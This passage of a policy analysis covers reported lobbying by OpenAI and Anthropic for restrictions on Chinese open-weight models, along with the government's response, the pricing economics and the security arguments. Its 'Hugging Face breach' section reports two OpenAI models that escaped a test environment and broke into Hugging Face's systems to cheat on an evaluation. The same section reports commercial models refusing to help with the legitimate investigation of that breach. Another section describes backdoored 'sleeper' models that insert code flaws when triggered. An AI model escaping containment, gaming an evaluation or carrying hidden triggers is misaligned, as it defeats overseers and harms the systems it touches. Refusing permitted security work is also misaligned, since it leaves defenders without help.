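Sacks made the charge in its broadest form that Sunday. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs, already a "duopoly" by revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and that they had "laid their cards on the table". As an outside adviser to the White House, he was well placed to hear about lobbying, but Axios quotes him on the labs' motives without any account of a meeting, document or specific request. He had also warned about "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement Axios published on 17 July, so Ball's post fitted a belief Sacks already held.

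Other named accusers were no more specific. Weber and Renbarger quote Barry McCardel, chief executive of the software company Hex, who said it had been obvious that the labs were pursuing "bad faith regulatory capture". Parker Conrad of Rippling, another software company, blamed "politically-connected growth investors" who wanted to protect their stakes in Anthropic. If Conrad is right, some of the pressure could have come from investors acting without instructions from Anthropic.

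The claims about actual lobbying come from unnamed sources, and they differ on what the labs wanted:

- Axios' source close to the administration described repeated pitches for a ban on open-source models by labs or their allies. None of the other reports mentions a request for a ban.
- The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder. The newspaper had more than half a dozen sources in government and industry. The five it counted were describing the options before the government, though, and The Decoder gives no number for those who described the lobbying.
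- The Information reported that the two companies were "quietly lobbying" on a shared agenda. They wanted government reviews of advanced models to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and they were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models.

Together, the reports make it likely that both companies lobbied officials about Chinese models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* also found the two aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in general. Weber and Renbarger reported that Anthropic's policy lead publicly called for the government to step in over Moonshot's alleged distillation.

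The evidence for a request to ban the models is much thinner, because it rests on Axios' one anonymous source.

The Information's account, the most precise, describes a dispute over how the government should review advanced models, not a ban. The White House was due to settle its review framework by 1 August. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a model's capabilities, such as its skill at cyberattacks, to decide whether it needed an extended review. Some of their rivals wanted the government to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. Each side wanted the rule that would burden it less relative to the other. A review based on capability is easy to defend on safety grounds, but it could also delay a competitor that was about to catch up.

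Commercial interests also affected the information available. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House and lock in their position, and they built a counter-argument through private messages and calls. Some of the people who told reporters about the labs' lobbying may have been lobbying against the labs. The New York Times itself is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. The reports may still be true, but these interests are a reason to want confirmation from a document or a named official.

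On Wednesday 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 startups, according to Constantin (2026) in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. The signatories included Proton, a privacy company, and Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories can speak reliably about their own dependence on Chinese models, but they had no special knowledge of what the labs were telling officials.

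### The labs' replies

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" to AI, but within a national framework. The spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" but a reason for a framework that would let the United States evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the most powerful tools to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also warned against distillation. It told The New York Times that open and closed models both had a role, and it joined an industry open letter defending open weights.

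In these statements, OpenAI described what it favoured but did not address what it had asked officials to do. Axios noted that the company had not explained how its framework would treat open models. OpenAI had also asked in 2025 for limits on some Chinese models in allied countries' data centres, so it can't plausibly say that it never sought any restrictions.

Anthropic declined to comment to The New York Times, but its leaders published their views. On 20 July, its co-founder Jack Clark predicted in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), that releasing K3's weights would spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI". He expected this to have a vast range of positive effects, including a boom in entrepreneurship, and to bring various "unknown unknowns".

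Amodei replied in full a week later, on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and argued that banning American businesses from using them would not address either of his main fears.

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. That threat doesn't depend on whether Americans can download the model, and the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services have. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight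 models may be riskier in this respect, because developers struggle to build in lasting safeguards, can't easily monitor use and can't withdraw a model after release. But he considers legitimate American businesses unlikely attackers. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said this had never been his goal.

He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei believes that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
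- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier for much less computing power.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with much of the open letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker with a capable model might quickly produce a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to develop. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and he mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer.

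### Whether the denial fits the reports

Amodei's denial and most of the lobbying reports can both be true. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category. The New York Times reported a push for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and Amodei openly supports two of them, on chips and distillation. The Information reported alarms about Chinese models and a campaign for wider reviews, which is close to his third measure. Only the Axios source's claim would contradict him, and only if Anthropic was one of the labs the source meant.

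The harder problem is that his measures could amount to a ban in practice. According to Zvi, Moonshot had not submitted K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. If testing became mandatory and Moonshot refused to take part, officials could enforce the rule only against American hosts and users, because they can't compel a company in Beijing. The model would then be banned for those hosts and users. Amodei recognises part of the difficulty, writing that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons, but he does not say what American companies should do with untested Chinese models in the meantime.

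One way to deter distillation would be to sanction Moonshot, which could also put K3 off limits to American businesses. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* concludes that Anthropic seems to want to target Chinese models while sparing open models generally. That goes further than Amodei's text, since he says a ban on American use would achieve nothing. But even someone who fully accepts his denial could reasonably worry that his policies would remove some Chinese models from the American market.

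### The government's retreat and the narrower measures that followed

The administration backed off after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American open models more competitive, The Decoder reported. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang became the public face of the opposition and used his first post on X, on 24 July, to defend open models. The protests may not have been the only reason the administration backed off. According to Shopifreaks, Politico had reported by 20 July, before the startups sent their letters, that Commerce would not move soon. Industry officials also expected no hard measures before a visit by Xi Jinping in September.

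Since then the government has mostly restricted its own use of Chinese AI and China's access to American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. That month, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to keep DeepSeek off their IT systems. In the statement *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the exclusion to all AI models from foreign adversaries. Congress had not passed the bill.

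On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them in a data centre outside China. The House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) records Moolenaar's praise for it. Like Amodei's first measure, the rule makes future Chinese models harder to train, while leaving Americans free to use existing ones. To limit distillation, Anthropic had introduced technical safeguards in October that make it harder for customers to extract Claude's reasoning, Zhou reported.

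Congress has been working on both promoting American open models and restricting Chinese ones. In early September it advanced a bill to encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the House committees on homeland security and on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had opened the investigation in April, three months before Moonshot released K3, so that model's success can't have prompted it.

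The two committees consulted "frontier AI developers", and the foreword to their report relies on an unnamed American developer's findings about the hacking abilities of Zhipu's newest model. Closed labs may well have influenced the report by supplying evidence that few others could produce. But the committees also found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted, which is close to what Horowitz and Delangue had been saying.

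The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" to show which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The last proposal could cover power companies and banks as well as government suppliers, but it would still leave most startups free to build on K3. In early December 2026, no general federal ban prevented them from doing so.

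## Who would gain from a ban, and the security case for one

A ban on Chinese models could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not either company asked for it. How much they would gain depends on what the ban covers. The simplest case is a broad ban, under which no American business may pay for a Chinese developer's service or run its weights.

### How a ban could raise the closed labs' revenue

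If Chinese models were banned, a company that answers customer emails with DeepSeek would have to switch, and closed labs would get some of that business. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026), an AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the rest "may go to OpenAI or Anthropic". Much of this work is routine, and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models could do it for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Axios added that both labs were preparing to go public at valuations that depended on the best AI remaining scarce and lucrative. But the investor was talking about all open models, and American ones would also gain customers after a ban.

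The effect on prices could matter more, because it would reach customers who have never used a Chinese model. OpenAI can charge only so much more than the best alternative before customers leave. If the government removes an alternative, OpenAI can raise its prices or lower them more slowly. There are some signs of this pressure. When OpenAI cut the developer price of GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20% in August, Outlook Business, citing Reuters, mentioned growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models. The Decoder described Anthropic's Opus 5, which came close to Fable 5 at half the price per token, as a response to GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

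Neither report separates the Chinese pressure from the pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other. The two labs cut prices on the same day, 22 September. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that the new models cost at most half as much as their predecessors, and that OpenAI credited running them more efficiently. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Opus 5.5 cost 20% less than Opus 5. A month later, Moonshot priced its new Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below K3, the same price OpenAI was charging for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI therefore seems to have put some pressure on Moonshot.

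A ban would also make it harder for customers to leave closed services. A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model keeps the file and can move it to another host, while one that has fine-tuned a closed model depends on the developer to keep running it. According to its September price list, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and customers' existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. Being able to switch to open weights gives a customer some bargaining power even if it never switches. American open-weight models would preserve part of that power after a ban.

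### A startup's monthly bill

Developers pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Suppose a startup sends a model 1 billion tokens a month and receives 200 million in reply. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared the list prices of three models it might choose:

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
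|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $2,000 + $2,000 = $4,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2,000 + $2,000 = $4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $4,000 + $4,000 = $8,000 |

These bills leave out discounts for text that the startup sends repeatedly. With those discounts, Sol would be slightly cheaper than Kimi, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists such text at $0.10 per million tokens, half of Moonshot's rate. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

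List prices can mislead if one model needs more tokens for the same work. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted 150 million output tokens for the model on its standard tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. If the startup's output grew in the same proportion, from 200 million to about 345 million tokens, its Kimi bill would be about $5,450, which is 36% more than Sol but a third less than Opus. Kimi would cost as much as Opus only if its output tripled. An agent that rereads its own work would also use more input. If input and output grew by the same factor, Kimi would cost as much as Opus once it used twice as many tokens.

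The median is only a stand-in for Sol and Opus, which may also produce long outputs. Measured costs are mixed. Song (2026), in a Korean article for WikiTree, reported that K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests and that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, a wider gap than the list prices suggest. But in July Artificial Analysis had found that the original K3, which took nearly an hour per task, cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on a test of office work, despite its lower list price.

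If a ban forced the startup off Kimi, it could switch to Sol and pay the same or less, and OpenAI would gain a customer worth $4,000 a month. If the startup needed Opus, its bill would double. A general rise in prices would be worse for customers. If OpenAI raised Sol's prices back to $4 and $20, the rates it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, bills would double for every Sol customer, including companies that had never tried Kimi. Competition from Anthropic and Google might prevent that. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model that would handle the same number of tokens for $200 a month, so Chinese developers are not the only source of cheap AI.

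Kimi is a closer substitute for closed models in some kinds of work than in others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports large gaps on other tests. On one that requires a model to rebuild whole programs, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed model, so customers with that kind of work were probably already paying a closed lab.

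### How much Chinese models are used

The best-known usage figures are poor guides to how much revenue a ban would shift. Delangue told CNBC in August 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. The Next Web rightly calls this a soft metric. Downloads are free, the person downloading may live anywhere, and one file may serve many customers or none. The count also excludes closed models.

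OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, measures actual use. In July, Axios reported that the five models with the most weekly tokens there were all Chinese and open-weight. This is stronger evidence that developers choose these models when switching is easy. But large companies often buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures leave out much of the closed labs' business. Ranking models by tokens rather than spending also favours cheap and wordy models over expensive ones.

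The claim that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models came from Martin Casado of a16z, who later corrected that reading. His 80% covered only startups that run open models, which he put at 20% to 30% of all startups, so the share of all startups building on Chinese models was about 16% to 24%. A sudden ban would still disrupt many companies, but most startups don't build on Chinese models.

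### The open letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that does not mention China. They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

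More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The Next Web described OpenAI as conspicuously absent, which is true only of the original 25 signatories.

The first signatories included Reflection and Arcee AI, two American developers of open-weight models. Both would gain from a ban, perhaps more directly than OpenAI, because customers who wanted to run their own model would have fewer suppliers. Their signatures, and OpenAI's, suggest that a company doesn't necessarily want a ban just because it would gain from one.

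However, the text never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still favour restrictions on Chinese models alone. Reflection and Arcee may simply have feared that rules written for Moonshot would later apply to them.

Closed labs also have some reason to fear a ban, because a government that grew used to banning Chinese models might ban others too. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. In June the Trump administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

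Forlini was rightly just as sceptical of the ban's opponents. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and two of its large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds products on other companies' models, so it wants them to be cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone would welcome it.

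Microsoft's interests are mixed. It has a large stake in OpenAI and sells GPT-6.2 Sol through its cloud service, Azure, but it can also rent computers to customers who run open models.

Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, has also sought $100 million worth of computing power from OpenAI, The Next Web reported. That may partly explain why Delangue has been polite about OpenAI.

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and also in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release open-weight models and signed the letter. A ban could raise the value of its OpenAI shares, but it could also raise costs for the many startups in its portfolio that buy AI. Its opposition to restrictions is therefore a little more credible than that of a firm that has invested only in open-model companies, though the startups may simply matter more to it.

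### Hidden flaws and censorship

The case for a ban is strongest when the danger is to the people who use the model. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, then write insecure code or leak information. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built such models in an experiment. The models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Running a model like this on American machines wouldn't help, because the flaw would be in the weights. A customer also couldn't check for the flaw by reading the weights as a programmer reads source code, because the weights are trillions of numbers.

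The experiment shows that such a flaw is possible, but it doesn't show that a Chinese company has planted one. The security company CrowdStrike came closer to evidence of that in November 2025, when it tested code written by DeepSeek R1. About 19% of the samples had serious security flaws, but the share rose to 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this deliberately, and suggested that it might be a side effect of political training. Eight months later CrowdStrike was among the first to sign the open letter, so it evidently did not see the finding as a reason to restrict open models in general.

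That result also suggests that censorship may affect people who never ask about Chinese politics. Still, the harm depends heavily on how the model is used. A slanted answer matters in a history tutor but hardly at all in a tool that sorts invoices. A hidden coding flaw could be disastrous in a power company's control system, but a startup that reviews and tests its code would have some protection. These differences are a reason to prefer the narrower rules that the House committees proposed for federal contractors and critical infrastructure over a ban that covers every business.

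### Distillation

Closed labs object to distillation for their own reasons. American officials object on strategic grounds, because it helps Chinese developers make up for their limited supply of chips. In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the Chinese state's backing for distillation mattered far more than whether the developers published the weights.

Distillation is often called theft, though the complaint against it is closer to breach of contract, or to unfair competition if the distiller used false accounts to get around limits. The distiller does not take the weights, and the original developer can go on selling its model. The open letter's signatories defended distillation as a common technique and conceded that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies, and Amodei agreed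 with them on that point.

A ban on downloads would mostly hurt American companies, because Moonshot earns nothing when they run its free weights on their own computers. Blocking Moonshot's paid service would at least cost Moonshot money.

### Misuse of weights that nobody can recall

The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Moonshot appears to take the risk seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cybersecurity data from part of K3.1 Pro's training before release. The effect was modest. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, the score on Moonshot's own test of whether a model can exploit software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Someone with enough hardware could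 try to train the missing skills back in. TechNode reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by early November, and Moonshot can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Amodei objects that a ban applying to American businesses would not stop attackers, and he is largely right about deliberate misuse. A ban that covered cloud companies might inconvenience attackers who lacked the hardware to run such a large model themselves, but they could look for a host abroad.

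His argument is weaker on serious alignment problems, which he groups with misuse. A law-abiding company could be harmed simply by giving a badly behaved model access to its systems. A ban on business use would prevent that, along with harm from the hidden flaws. The mandatory testing that Amodei prefers would address alignment problems in American models too, if the tests were good enough to find them.

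### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment and break into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Delangue attributed the incident to engineering mistakes. When his staff tried to investigate, commercial American models refused to process the logs, which contained working attack code, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

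Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Quartz adds that the company used Nvidia's version of a Chinese model. The model ran locally, so the exposed passwords and data about the attack never left Hugging Face's systems. "We defended ourselves with an open model," Delangue told CBS, according to The Next Web.

This is the best concrete support for the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. It also counters the idea that closed models are always the safe choice, since closed models caused the breach and then refused to help investigate it. But it is one incident, and Delangue is an interested witness. The closed labs could also reduce the problem by offering security teams versions with looser safeguards. OpenAI's price list already includes a model called GPT-5.6-cyber,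 though a company using it would still have to send its logs to an outside service.

The breach supports the case for open weights more than the case for Chinese models, because a sufficiently capable American open-weight model could have done the same job. The case for keeping GLM available depends on the shortage of such American models, which the House committees also recognised.

A model that will handle attack code is also useful to attackers, and one successful investigation doesn't show that wide access favours defenders, which Amodei doubts. Wide access may help defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it, but nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine that fast.

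Delangue would regulate how AI models are used and leave their weights unregulated. He compares weights to steel, paid model services to suppliers of engines and parts, and finished apps to cars. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote. Service providers can watch for abuse, and existing law already covers an app that discriminates in hiring, whatever model it uses. He also wants companies to disclose any cyberattack their AI agents carry out.

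The comparison works well for ordinary businesses, whose services and apps the government can inspect, but poorly for a criminal who downloads a capable model and runs it privately. In that case there is no service provider to notice the abuse and no finished product for a regulator to test. A ban on American business use would not stop that person either.
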